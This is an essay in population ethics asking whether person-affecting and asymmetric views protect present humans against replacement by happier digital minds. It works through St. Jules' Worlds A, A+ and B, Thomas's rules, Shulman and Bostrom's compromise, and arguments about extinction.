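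Hong concludes that any two populations with different members must be incomparable, and admits that one might balk at this. His argument supports a slightly narrower claim, which covers only pairs of worlds where nobody who exists in both is better off in one than in the other. He concedes in a note that, on a strong view, a world with one more person could still be better if everyone else gained.

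Complete incomparability protects people very badly. Suppose we can either let Alice live or kill her to produce Bob. Hong notes that, on this version of the view, the two outcomes are incomparable because only one contains Bob. We therefore could not call killing Alice worse. Successionists who want only permission to replace us could accept that.

He compares the sweeping view to the one the philosopher Ralf Bader holds in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, which is less sweeping because it makes only populations of different sizes incomparable. Bader argues that "better for" makes sense only when there are two lives to compare, and someone who never exists has no life. On his view, we can still compare populations of the same size place by place, regardless of who fills each place, and the one with more total welfare is better.

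Bader's view therefore blocks Hong's sequence only because each step adds nine to the headcount. If exactly 100 super-beneficiaries with welfare 100 replaced 100 humans with welfare 1, the view would rank the all-digital world higher. If there were 101 super-beneficiaries, the two worlds would be incomparable. Nobody could plan a future population that precisely, so in practice the view would rarely count for or against replacement.

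### Eight billion deaths and eleven trillion births

Hong compares possible future populations, so nobody in his sequence has to die early. Michael St. Jules gives a more brutal example in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Repugnance and replacement*. Welfare levels in his example cover a whole life, so an early death lowers them.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion humans alive now | 1,000 each | 10 each, because somebody kills them early |
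| Future humans | 1 trillion, at 1,000 each | None |
| Digital minds | None | 11 trillion, at 10,000 each |
| Total welfare | About 1 quadrillion | About 110 quadrillion |

The digital minds are not copies of the dead humans. The original example also has a third world, in which digital minds serve humans. On the total view, World B is better by about 109 quadrillion units.

On a narrow necessitarian view, only the 8 billion present humans count, because only they exist in both worlds. Each loses 990 units in World B, a total loss of 7.92 trillion. The trillion future humans and the 11 trillion digital minds are all contingent, so their good lives don't count, and we ought to choose World A. The answer would be the same even if the digital minds were a million times happier. No view in population ethics blocks the replacement argument more firmly, but the verdict rests entirely on the loss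 to people alive today, and the view would no longer favor World A if they lost nothing.

Softening the view can also remove its verdict against replacement. Thomas sets out four theories of the procreation asymmetry, one for each combination of hard or soft with narrow or wide, and considers the narrow, soft one the most natural theoretically. On that theory, the good lives of contingent people can never require us to choose an option, but they can cancel reasons against it. The good lives in World B exceed those in World A by 109 quadrillion units, which easily cancels a loss of 7.92 trillion units, so either world would be permissible.

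Thomas mentions that good lives might cancel harms at a discount, say at half their value, but that would not change the result here. World B would be impermissible only if a unit of welfare in a new good life cancelled less than one fourteen-thousandth of a unit of harm.

### How the wide verdict brings replacement back

Most people want a view on which Clare ought to wait two months and have the healthier child, and on which present people ought to make some sacrifices to protect the climate, and that requires a wide view. Thomas's 2019 talk explains a wide, hard rule in plain terms, and the accompanying working paper gives the formula. The working paper also has material on hard views that isn't in the published article. To choose between two outcomes under this rule, we add up three things.

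- The change in total welfare for necessary people, who exist in both outcomes.
- The change in welfare for a matched number of contingent people. If one outcome has 3 newcomers and the other has 10, we compare 3 with 3, using the average welfare of the newcomers in each outcome.
- The total welfare of the excess newcomers, here the other 7, but only if it is negative.

The excess people are a statistical device, not particular newcomers. Thomas derives the formula by treating every way of pairing up the newcomers as equally likely.

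Under this rule, Clare ought to wait. She will have one child either way, so we compare a newcomer who lives to forty with one who lives to eighty. In the costly addition, Eve, Cain and Abel are all excess people with good lives, so the rule gives their lives no weight. That leaves only Adam's loss, so we must not add them. The rule thus seems to give existing people just the protection we would want against large numbers of happy newcomers.

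Thomas doesn't discuss Worlds A and B, so the following application of his rule is not his own.

- Necessary people: 8 billion × (10 − 1,000) = −7.92 trillion.
- Matched newcomers: 1 trillion × (10,000 − 1,000) = +9,000 trillion, or 9 quadrillion.
- Excess newcomers: 10 trillion digital minds with good lives, which count for 0.

The rule ranks World B higher by more than a thousand to one. It leaves out most of the digital minds, as a defender of neutrality would hope, but the first trillion are enough to produce this result.

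Under the wide, hard rule, the choice depends on how many future humans World A would contain. Each one adds 9,000 units to the case for World B, so 880 million of them, or about one for every nine people alive now, would exactly balance the loss of 7.92 trillion. With any more than that, the rule favours replacement. If World A contained no future humans, there would be nobody to match with the digital minds, and we ought to choose World A. The rule therefore blocks the case for replacement only if the present generation would be more or less the last one even if it were not replaced.

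The digital minds don't need to be much happier than the humans they replace, either. With a trillion matched pairs, a gain of 8 units per pair is enough to outweigh the deaths of everyone alive, so digital minds with a welfare of 1,008 could replace humans with a welfare of 1,000.

The digital minds don't need to be numerous. Suppose World B contained only 1 billion of them, still at 10,000 each. The matched gain would be 9 trillion units, which still exceeds 7.92 trillion. The other 999 billion future humans in World A would be excess people with good lives, so their absence would not count as a loss. The total view would rank this version of World B far below World A, because it contains about a hundredth of the welfare. So a rule designed to respect neutrality about happy lives can favour replacing humanity in a case where the total view would forbid it.

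The underlying difficulty is that World B has the same structure as protecting the climate. In Hong's environmental example, present people give up 10 units so that different, better-off people will live in the future. In World B they give up 990 units, and the better-off people are digital. Any view that recommends the environmental sacrifice because the future people would be better off, whoever they are, also provides what Shiller's argument needs, without the creation premise. Frick's Selection Requirement lends the argument some support too.

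St. Jules argues that wide views should usually favour World B and doesn't find this very counterintuitive. We already think people today should make some sacrifices for future generations whose identities depend on what we do, and it's unclear why it should matter whether those future people are human. The obvious reply is that dying is much more than "some sacrifice". St. Jules accepts that World B may be too unfair to the humans alive now, and suggests that a wide view that gives priority to the worse off could favour World A.

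### Trying to keep the wide view and the humans

Ordinary forms of priority don't come close to blocking the case for replacement. If we count the square root of each person's welfare, as in the earlier prioritarian example, each present human loses about 28 and each matched newcomer gains about 68. There are 125 matched newcomers for every present human, so the total gains from World B are still about 300 times the losses. Giving extra weight to existing people, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, would block replacement only if we counted each unit of a present person's welfare more than 1,100 times as heavily as a future person's, and someone who accepted that weighting would do almost nothing about climate change.

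A better response may be to deny that humans and digital minds make suitable pairs. Thomas describes a counterexample from the philosopher David Boonin to the idea that it makes no difference who the better-off being is. Suppose we could create either a horse with a good life for a horse or a human with a much better life. Creating the horse doesn't seem wrong. Perhaps, then, we should match newcomers only with others of roughly their own kind, so that we could pair Clare's two possible children but not a child and a foal.

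If super-beneficiaries are to us as we are to horses, continuing to have human children would be equally innocent. Nobody in World A would have a counterpart in World B, and every digital mind would be an unmatched newcomer with a good life, so the loss to present humans would settle the question in favour of World A. We could still say that Clare ought to wait and that we ought to protect the climate.

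This defence is promising, but it needs an account of which differences between beings matter. Counting a difference in material alone would conflict with the principle that a mind's moral status doesn't depend on what it runs on. A digital mind that worked exactly like a human one would presumably be a fair match for a human child, and the digital minds in World B might be like that but have better lives. So the more human-like the successors, the weaker the defence would be.

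The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a different, two-step approach, which St. Jules adapts. First we rule out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people. Then we choose whichever remaining outcome is best for the necessary people. The first step lets us say that Clare should wait. Worlds A and B have different numbers of people, so the first step rules out neither, and we choose World A in the second.

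Like Bader's view, this depends on headcounts. It protects us only because the two worlds happen to contain different numbers of people. If World B had exactly a trillion digital minds, the numbers would be equal and the first step would eliminate World A. St. Jules dislikes this sensitivity and suggests ruling out any outcome that is worse according to every theory in some chosen set, for instance both the total and the average view. But World B has a higher total and a higher average than World A, so with that set the revised first step would eliminate World A whatever the exact headcounts.

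### When some human lives are bad

Assuming that everyone in Worlds A and B has a good life favors World A. A real future with a trillion humans would include some lives not worth living, and asymmetric views count those in full. Suppose 1 percent of the future humans in World A, 10 billion people, had lives as bad as the others' were good, at −1,000 units each. Those lives would total −10 trillion units. If the digital minds had no bad lives, avoiding the bad human lives would outweigh the 7.92 trillion units that present humans lose in World B.

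On the complaint explanation, World B is now the better choice, because people would have larger complaints about World A. Thomas's narrow, hard rule also favors World B. The rule allows good contingent lives to offset bad ones, but only after it compares the two worlds' bad lives and, separately, their good lives. World B does better on both comparisons, so World A's 990 billion happy future humans do not offset its bad lives.

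Thomas considers another version, in which each world's good lives offset its own bad lives before we compare the worlds. World A's good lives would then fully offset its bad ones, and we ought to choose World A. He tentatively rejects this version because of a case in which we can create either Eve at welfare 5 and Cain at −1, or only Abel at 5. It seems wrong to choose Eve and Cain when we could have had an equally happy person and no miserable one, but this version permits it. So whether a narrow view protects humanity in a realistic future may depend on a technical choice that, as far as he knew, nobody had discussed.

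The table shows what follows from each theory when World B is the same throughout and only the humans in World A change.

| View | 1 trillion happy future humans | No future humans | 1 trillion future humans, 1% with bad lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | World B | World B | World B |
| Narrow, hard | World A | World A | World B |
| Narrow, soft | Either | Either | World B |
| Wide, hard | World B | World A | World B |
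| Wide, soft | World B | Either | World B |

The right-hand column generously assumes that digital minds never have bad lives. If one in a thousand of the 11 trillion had a welfare of −1,000, World B would contain more bad life than World A, and the narrow, hard rule would favour World A again. Shulman and Bostrom point out that asymmetric views therefore give us strong reasons to avoid creating digital minds with terrible lives, even if this requires large sacrifices from existing humans.

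They also mention asymmetric views on which we must keep the total welfare of the future above zero. Someone who holds such a view and expects a lot of suffering may think it very important to create happy super-beneficiaries to make up for it. One billion digital minds at 10,000 would offset all the bad lives in the right-hand column. Such a view would then require us to create happy beings in large numbers, even though it starts by denying any duty to create them.

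### Doubt about the theory, and rights against killing

Few people are certain of any view in population ethics, and the numbers involved are so large that a small doubt can change the verdict. Suppose you are almost sure that a narrow, hard view is right and give the rest of your confidence to the total view. One way to handle such doubts is to weight what is at stake on each view by how likely you think it is to be true, assuming that a unit of welfare means the same on both. In the original example, the total view favours World B by 109 quadrillion units, and the narrow view favours the other world by 7.92 trillion. A chance of about one in 14,000 that the total view is right would be enough to favour World B.

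Shulman and Bostrom recognise that reasoning of this kind could lead someone to spend all resources on super-beneficiaries while thinking it unlikely that this is the best use of them. They find it more plausible that even someone who thinks super-beneficiaries should probably get everything ought to set aside some resources for existing humans, in case that is a mistake.

None of this affects the plainest objection to World B, that it involves killing eight billion people. Even someone who accepts the total view can hold that people have a right not to be killed for others' benefit. Thomas restricts his theories to "considerations of impartial beneficence" and treats rights as something that could be added to the asymmetry or to the total view.

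Rights can also protect property. According to Shulman and Bostrom, deontological theories, which judge acts partly by duties and constraints and not only by results, often treat giving away all one's own resources as admirable but optional, and taking other people's as impermissible. So even if super-beneficiaries could make far better use of our resources, it wouldn't follow that anyone may take them.

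Rights also help where the person-affecting check was weakest. The humans alive in two hundred years may owe their existence to our decision to create digital minds, so it is hard to say that the decision harmed them. But anyone who killed them would still violate their rights, because a person's right to life doesn't depend on how she came to exist. It is less clear that this gives us a duty not to create beings who might kill them.

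Many people who believe in rights think it is permissible to kill an innocent person if enough is at stake, so the protection a right offers depends partly on how much welfare the killing would add. On the wide, hard rule, World B offers a gain of about 1.1 million units for each person killed, as much welfare as 1,100 future humans would have in World A. On the total view, the gain is more than ten times larger. On a narrow, hard view, there is no gain to weigh against the killing, at least if no future human lives are bad. For anyone who thinks rights can be outweighed, a narrow view and a right to life therefore support each other, while a wide view weakens the right's protection.

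In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that the usual constraints on doing harm, combined with the long-run effects of our everyday actions, imply that we should try to do as little as possible. The reply they find most promising is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty of beneficence focused on the long term. This would be awkward for anyone defending humanity against replacement, because the happiness of future digital minds could count towards that duty.

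This argument seems weaker against a constraint on deliberate killing than against a general constraint on causing harm. A trip to the supermarket may unforeseeably lead to somebody's death decades later, whereas the killing in World B is planned. Shiller's gradual and voluntary extinction involves no killing, so a right not to be killed gives nobody grounds to object to it.

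## What changes once the digital minds exist?

On a narrow, hard view, we ought not to choose World B, where somebody kills eight billion people to make way for eleven trillion happy digital minds, because the minds' happiness gives us no reason to create them. Once the minds exist, this argument no longer applies. If they are already running and a government has to decide how much electricity to allow them, presentists count them because they exist at the time of the choice, necessitarians because they exist whatever the government decides, and actualists because they are actual. Defenders of Narveson's slogan favour making existing people happy, and the minds are now among those people.

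Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that the complications from person-affecting principles "drop away" once the digital minds exist. Assuming everyone complies, simple utilitarianism would then require us to give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. A person-affecting view that otherwise just adds up welfare leads to much the same conclusion.

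The view still makes some difference, because who counts as necessary depends on the choice. A copy that nobody has made yet is contingent, so the welfare it would have is no reason to make it, however many copies are already running. But this dependence on the choice can also work against humans. Carl Shulman's *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) describes how the philosopher Michael Plant uses a view that counts only necessary people to favour helping long-lived creatures that already exist (humans and dogs, but not chickens or ants), since almost anything we do soon changes who is born. A well-maintained digital mind could outlive any human. Two centuries after its creation, it would still be a necessary person in every decision, while each new generation of humans would be contingent. Necessitarianism, which protected present humans so firmly against World B, would by then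 count the old digital minds and the humans still alive, and attach no value to adding more happy humans after them.

### Stipends, votes and copies

Shulman and Bostrom think three widely accepted principles may be enough to get humans into difficulty, even without utilitarianism: transfer payments that don't discriminate, political equality, and the freedom to reproduce.

People often propose a universal basic income as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a world fund pays eight billion humans $10,000 a year each, and 800 billion digital minds then qualify. If the fund stays the same size, equal shares would be about $99 a year. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a human would starve. Spending the money where it does the most good would be even worse for humans, since it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. The minds' wages might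 also fall towards the cost of running them, because anyone who can pay for the hardware can make more workers, so the need for transfers would have no natural limit.

Short lives would strengthen these claims. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to favour deleting obsolete minds and immediately replacing them with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. A mind that could live for centuries but faces deletion next month arguably suffers a large deprivation, and has an especially strong claim to the resources that would keep it running.

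Voting raises the same problem. If each mind has one vote, a vast digital majority would control taxes, transfers and the property laws that human savings depend on.

Limiting how fast digital minds copy themselves would ease these problems, but the same limits on humans would look like an attack on reproductive liberty. Shulman and Bostrom reply by imagining humans with the same powers. If people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, we would surely regulate it, perhaps by making would-be parents post a bond or apply for a permit. If people could duplicate themselves before elections, we might make them split one vote with their duplicates. Rules we would accept for humans in that position may also be acceptable for digital minds.

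A person-affecting view strengthens the human case for a quota on new digital minds. On the total view, every happy copy that a quota prevents is a loss, whereas on a person-affecting view only the would-be parent loses anything. But a quota wouldn't settle how to divide wealth, because existing minds can also spend extra wealth on running faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this benefit goes to individuals who already exist, which makes it especially important for person-affecting views, and that at low speeds it grows almost in proportion to the spending. Even a fixed population of digital minds could therefore benefit from much more than its share of wealth.

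### Agar's reason for not creating them

If fairness to the new minds would require us to give up this much, perhaps we should avoid creating minds to whom we would owe it. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar 2012) develops Agar's 2010 case against posthumans in more detail. It concerns "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. They differ from super-beneficiaries because their interests would count for more than ours even if those interests were no larger. The argument applies fairly well to super-beneficiaries too, because they would also have a stronger claim than we do.

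Agar thinks we would suffer even in an orderly transition in which post-persons treat us exactly as we deserve. Most of us accept that scientists may perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and Agar reasons that post-persons might have the same justification for experimenting on us. Opportunities to benefit beings of higher status by sacrificing beings of lower status arise far more often than emergencies do. He also doubts that we would get much in return. Rhesus monkeys have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease, but a doctor would get into trouble for putting a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list.

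On Agar's assumptions, such treatment would be just, so our complaint would be about the earlier decision to create beings to whom we would owe so much. He compares the orderly transition to an orderly response to climate change, in which officials share out the remaining food and shelter fairly and the people who go without have a grievance against whoever let things get that bad. Since we have no obligation to create post-persons, he concludes that we should not.

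Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects to both halves of this. He argues that the comparison with monkeys is unreliable, because humans often mistreat animals and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The fair comparison is with a world where humans treat animals only in morally justified ways, and it isn't clear that animals would be worse off there than in a world without us. He also argues that even an uncompensated loss to us might be worth it. He imagines a god-like observer who can add humans to a world that contains only other animals. The animals will be worse off, but many of the humans will have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not at all clear that the observer should refuse, and Douglas thinks we may have a similar reason to create post-persons.

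This reply depends on the creation premise, so a defender of Agar has to deny that premise. Agar explicitly claims only that we have no duty to create happy beings, which isn't enough. Only a hard view supports his conclusion, and if the view is also wide, the conclusion can fail as it did with World B. On a soft view, we may either create the minds or refuse to. The non-identity problem again limits the protection to people who are alive now or will be very soon.

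Actualists cannot easily support Agar either. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer considers a case from Melinda Roberts in which we can either leave A with a welfare of 100 and not create B, or reduce A to 0 and create B at 100. Spencer thinks that if we don't create B, not creating B was obligatory, but if we do, either choice was permissible. Suppose B would have a welfare of 1,000 instead. By the same reasoning, creating B would presumably be obligatory if we did it, and not creating B would still be obligatory if we didn't. Actualists would then judge either choice right after we made it, so their view can't guide a parliament that has yet to vote.

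### Servants who cost nobody anything

Agar assumes the new beings will be a burden. People who want to build digital minds mostly expect the opposite, at least at the start. St. Jules adds a third possibility to Worlds A and B in *Repugnance and replacement*.

| | World A | World A+ | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion present humans | 1,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 each |
| 1 trillion future humans | 1,000 each | 2,000 each | Never born |
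| Digital minds | None | 10 trillion, at 1 each | The same 10 trillion and 1 trillion more, at 10,000 each |

In World A+ the digital minds serve humans, and their lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Michael Huemer calls a step like the one from A to A+ "benign addition". Every human gains 1,000 units, and the minds have no complaint about being created, since their lives are worth living. Even a hard view permits this step, and if we care about humans and have only these two options, we should take it.

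B is better than A+. The ten trillion servants exist in both, so their welfare counts, and each would gain 9,999 units in B. Their total gain would be about 100 quadrillion units, while the present humans would lose roughly 16 trillion in total, falling from 2,000 each to 10. A narrow view gives no weight to the trillion future humans who are never born, but even if we counted their lives as a loss of 2,000 units each, the servants' gain would be about fifty times the humans' total loss. Fairness also favors B, because the worst-off beings in A+ are by far the most numerous.

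But on a narrow, hard view A is still better than B, so the ranking is circular, with A+ better than A, B better than A+, and A better than B. Someone who compares the worlds one pair at a time will accept the servants, then free them, and end up in the world that narrow views were supposed to prevent.

Person-affecting views differ about which world to choose when all three are available. The right-hand column of the table follows St. Jules except in one row, and the middle column applies the same theories to A and B alone.

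| View | A or B only | A, A+ or B |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | A | A+ |
| Necessitarianism | A | A+ |
| Dasgupta, first stage compares equal numbers | A | A |
| Dasgupta, first stage compares identical populations | A | A+ (St. Jules gives A) |
| Dasgupta, fully wide | B | B |
| Meacham's harm minimisation | B (A without his pairing of newcomers) | B |
| Weak actualism | Either | B |
| Thomas 2019, narrow and hard | A | B |
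| Thomas 2023 | Either | B |

Presentists and necessitarians choose A+ because it is best for the eight billion present humans, the only people they consider. Dasgupta's method first rules out A+ as worse than B, which it can do because both contain 11.008 trillion individuals. It then picks A over B because A is better for the necessary people. If B had one more digital mind, the numbers would no longer match and the method would select A+. The stricter version, which compares only outcomes with the same people, can't rule out A+, because B replaces a trillion humans with a trillion other minds. St. Jules lists A as this version's choice, but his own definition of the version seems to lead to A+.

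Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, measures harm by how far each person who exists falls short of the best life she could have had under any available option, and tells us to minimise the total. Creating someone with a bad life harms her, because he treats not existing as a welfare of 0, but failing to create someone with a good life harms no one. In the three-way choice, A+ does enormous harm because the servants could have had 10,000 each. A also does a lot of harm, because each of its 1.008 trillion humans could have had 2,000. B harms only the present humans, so it is the best option on this view. Meacham also pairs up as many newcomers as possible across outcomes, which lets him say that Parfit's teenage mother should wait. This pairing favours B even when A+ is unavailable.

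On weak actualism, an option is permissible if no other would be better for the people who would exist if we chose it. A fails because its humans would be better off in A+, and A+ fails because its population would do better overall in B. B passes because its trillions of happy inhabitants would do worse overall in A or A+. Thomas's 2019 paper handles cycles with a method the voting theorist Markus Schulze devised for elections. Here, that means ignoring the narrowest victory in the cycle. A beats B by 7.92 trillion units, far less than the 1,008 trillion by which A+ beats A, so we ignore A's victory over B, and B wins. On the 2023 theory, one outcome beats another only if it has both less harm and more total welfare, and we may choose any outcome that nothing beats. A+ beats A and B beats A+, so we may choose only B.

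If servants would have raised each human's welfare by only 5 units instead of 1,000, Thomas's narrow, hard view would favour A, and so would harm minimisation without the pairing. Both stop favouring A at a gain of about 8 units per human. Perversely, above that point, the more the servants would have benefited us, the stronger the case on these theories for a world that kills us all.

### Refusing the servants

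Anyone who can see where the circle leads might prefer not to start. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, gives a small example with the same structure, which also illustrates Agar's argument. We can leave Alice alone with a welfare of 3, or we can create Bob and then choose between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5, or Alice 4 and Bob 1. Once Bob exists his interests count, so we would choose the first division, which has the larger total. Before we create him, we care only about Alice, because Bob need never exist. Since we know that creating Bob would leave her with 2, we should leave her alone with 3.

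The drawback is that Alice gets 3 although there was a way to give her 4, and Gustafsson counts this against views that ignore merely possible people. Someone who instead follows the best plan creates Bob, intending to give Alice 4, but then finds that she ought to give Alice only 2. Humans who built servants, fully intending to keep them as servants, would be in the same position if they later took their own principles seriously.

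Gustafsson stipulates that the earlier chooser has no control over the later choice. If so, the 4 was never available and refusing is sensible. With digital minds, the stipulation may understate the problem, since ten trillion servants with votes would make the second choice themselves.

St. Jules thinks we should refuse to create the minds even if we could be sure of staying in A+. A+ seems too selfish to him when B is available, and if we chose it, humans and minds together would judge that B would have been better. If we stay in A, the only people we deprive are ourselves. A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that a being whose alternative was not to exist has no grounds for calling its modest life unfair. On this view, the only thing wrong with A+ is the risk that we will later have to move to B.

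The commenter also gives a case in which Dasgupta's method, the rule St. Jules prefers, leaves the original people far worse off than they could be. Suppose a million people would have a welfare of 4 if they stayed alone. If they added 99 million others at 1 each, their own welfare would rise to 200. In a third option, the same 100 million people would all have 3. Dasgupta's method rules out the second option because its total welfare is 299 million, against 300 million in the third. It then selects the first, where the original people stay at 4. It is strange for a theory about what is good for particular people to make them give up 196 units each over a difference that small. St. Jules answers that the method first settles what is unambiguously best and only then considers who is affected, and he allows that it could be wrong about what is unambiguously best.

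### A ten-thousandth for the humans

Shulman and Bostrom offer a compromise between refusing and replacing that leaves humans 0.01% of resources. A total utilitarian would give up almost nothing by accepting it. If digital minds made the economy ten million times larger, the human share would be a thousand times the size of the present world economy, and owning more makes a human better off only up to a point.

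Both sides could therefore agree beforehand, for different reasons. People who aren't sure which moral theory is right would avoid a disastrous mistake, and people who are sure would give up very little to placate those who disagree. Neither would have to gamble on winning a struggle for control. Shulman and Bostrom think the agreement should also include strong safeguards against creating minds with terrible lives, since humans can thrive without them and nearly every moral view condemns creating them.

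If the compromise works, it answers Agar as well. Present humans would be richer than if nobody had created the minds, so even on a narrow, hard view there would be no loss. The compromise also removes the unfairness that led from A+ to B. In A+, humans had two thousand times the servants' welfare, whereas super-beneficiaries with 99.99% of everything would be better off than we are.

An arrangement between humans and digital minds would still be vulnerable to anyone who simply adds up the welfare of existing beings. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder part of the problem is keeping the arrangement secure and morally permissible after one side vastly outnumbers and outpaces the other. They point out that we already think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

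Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have excellent lives and want to uphold the agreement, including when they design their own successors. That means choosing what the minds will want before they exist, and many people would object to parents who did this to a child by editing genes. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences, though they don't claim that these fully answer the objection. A child has a natural default that parents can leave alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have buried inclinations that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while engineers might be able to build a digital mind without that inner conflict.

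## Do these views give any reason to want humanity to continue?

An agreement that sets aside 0.01% of all resources for humans is useful only while there are humans to claim them. Hard person-affecting views give us a reason not to impoverish the people alive today, but they don't explain why those people should have human descendants. Being neutral about creating happy beings means being neutral about human babies as well as digital minds. Hong argues against person-affecting theorists that if creating a super-beneficiary doesn't improve the world, neither does creating a human, so we have no reason to prefer the human.

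### Replacement without killing

Narrow, hard views opposed World B only because of what eight billion people lost by being killed. In a gentler version, everyone now alive lives a full life at a welfare of 1,000, as in World A, and they choose to have no more children. Eleven trillion digital minds follow them, with a welfare of 10,000 each. This resembles Shiller's gradual and voluntary extinction, so nobody's right to life is at stake. The table compares this artificial future with World A's human future (a trillion more humans at 1,000 each) and with an empty future, in which nobody comes after us. All the later lives are good.

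| View | Human or artificial future | Human or empty future | Artificial or empty future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Artificial | Human | Artificial |
| Narrow (hard or soft) | Either | Either | Either |
| Wide (hard or soft) | Artificial | Either | Either |

On a narrow view, we may choose any of the three futures, because present people lose nothing in any of them.

Wide views are worse for humanity. The matched newcomers are better off in the artificial future, as they were in World B, so we ought to choose it over the human future. Here an advantage of one unit per life would be enough, because there is no loss to present people to weigh against it. But we may still choose the empty future over either of the others, because wide views don't count the absence of unmatched good lives as a loss. If all three futures are available and we may choose any that no other beats, the human future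 is the only one we must avoid.

### The gap between 99% and everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to think the larger gap is between peace and the first war, but he thinks the gap between the two wars is "very much greater". His reason is that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so nearly all of civilisation's history could still be ahead.

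A hard person-affecting view reverses Parfit's ranking. With today's population, the first war kills about 7.9 billion people, and the second kills 80 million more. If the losses to those people are all that matters, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. A wide view could make the difference between peace and the first war larger still, because the people born after a nuclear war would probably be worse off than the different people who would have been born in peace. It adds nothing to the difference between the two wars, because nobody is born after the second war to be matched with the descendants of the first war's survivors.

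Parfit offers two grounds for his ranking. Classical utilitarians can appeal to the enormous sum of happiness that a total war would prevent, but anyone who is neutral about creating happy lives must reject this. Other people care much less about the sum of happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, whose highest achievements would probably come in future centuries. Someone with person-affecting views about welfare can accept this second ground. But it is a reason to want civilisation to continue, and digital minds might carry on science and the arts without us.

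Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts opinions about extinction into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, while further-loss views hold that our no longer existing is also a loss. Parfit holds a further-loss view, and a person-affecting view on its own is an equivalence view.

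In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen explains why the deaths alone can seem insufficient to explain what is terrible about extinction. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will live on after them.

### The infertility pill

Critics object that person-affecting views make extinction too easy to justify. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that would make everyone alive as well off as possible but infertile. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) assigns welfare levels to this case. If everyone takes the pill, existing people have a welfare of 10 and there are no future people. If many decline, existing people have 8, and a great many future people have 10 each. A hard view requires us to take the pill, ending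 the species for a gain of two units per existing person, and a soft view permits it.

McMahan regards human extinction as the worst outcome that is practically possible, and he thinks the pill makes things worse. Since the pill is better for everyone who exists, he infers that it makes things worse because of what happens to the people who will now never exist. He argues that these people matter for their own sakes, and not just because their welfare would add to a total.

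Melinda Roberts agrees with him that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who has it, but she denies that every loss matters. On her view, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. This implies both halves of the procreation asymmetry, and it means that preventing happy people from existing doesn't make taking the pill any worse.

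She also holds that creating happy people is neutral only if we could not have made those same people happier. If we could have, creating them may make things worse even though nobody else loses.

This objection shows that McMahan's argument is incomplete, because he needs all of a person's losses to count but has shown only that the person counts. The objection is less likely to persuade anyone who already thinks that missing out on a whole life is a serious loss. But Roberts points to an uncomfortable consequence of the opposite view. If extinction is the worst thing that could happen, we would presumably have to prevent it even if survival made life much worse for many existing or future people.

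### A few miserable people in every hundred thousand

Some asymmetric views go further and favour extinction, because any large future would contain bad lives. The philosopher Nils Holtug describes a case in which the last few people on Earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and will be equally happy either way. If they repopulate it, about one in every 100,000 of their descendants will be miserable. On these views, they ought to let humanity end. At Holtug's rate, a trillion future humans would include ten million miserable ones.

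Meacham, whose harm-minimising theory is open to this objection, replies that extinction is a bad test case because it brings in our intuitions about whether people want children, whether they have a right to them, and whether the survival of a species is valuable in itself. He suggests a cleaner case, in which a deity chooses between two worlds, both full of happy people who will reproduce forever. One world also contains two more people, one as happy as you like and the other with a life slightly too bad to be worth living. His theory implies that the deity should leave out the pair, and Meacham no longer finds that wrong when the case is put this way.

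Knutsson (2015) develops this reply. He imagines a small group who look after the most beautiful place on Earth and are the last speakers of an ancient language. If they have no children, both will disappear. Most of us would want them to have children, but this is no evidence that happy lives make the world better, because the case also involves nature and a language. Knutsson argues that Holtug tried to compare outcomes that differ only in welfare but failed. Someone who recoils from extinction may be rejecting the assumption that only welfare matters (welfarism) rather than the asymmetry. Similarly, environmentalists want a species to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible.

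Knutsson isolates the value of extra lives by imagining that humanity will die out after ten more generations whatever happens, and that everyone will have a good life. The only difference is whether each generation contains 100 people or 200, which has no effect on art, knowledge or nature. Very few people would feel that the smaller population was a disaster.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats horror at extinction as a refutation of neutrality. But the cleaned-up cases are small in scale, and people who accept Parfit's first ground think scale is what matters. Also, if culture and the species explain our horror, then person-affecting principles don't, and a welfarist who holds them still has no reason to regret the empty future.

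Meacham adds two practical points. First, deciding to have a child changes many other lives, some of them for the worse, but so does deciding not to, and we can't assume that procreation does more harm on balance. This argument works for one couple but is much less convincing for a whole species, since after the last human dies there are no more people for the decision to affect. Second, if we judge a possible child's life by her expected welfare, a one in 100,000 chance of misery still leaves her with excellent prospects, so creating her does no expected harm.

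Frick defends procreation by comparing the complaints that different people could make. A child who would be miserable has a strong complaint against a rule permitting people to have children, but Frick discounts it by how unlikely she is to exist and be miserable. He weighs this against the certain and heavy burden that a ban would place on would-be parents. This is a sensible defence of ordinary parents, but it does less to justify procreation by Holtug's last inhabitants, who will be just as happy without children.

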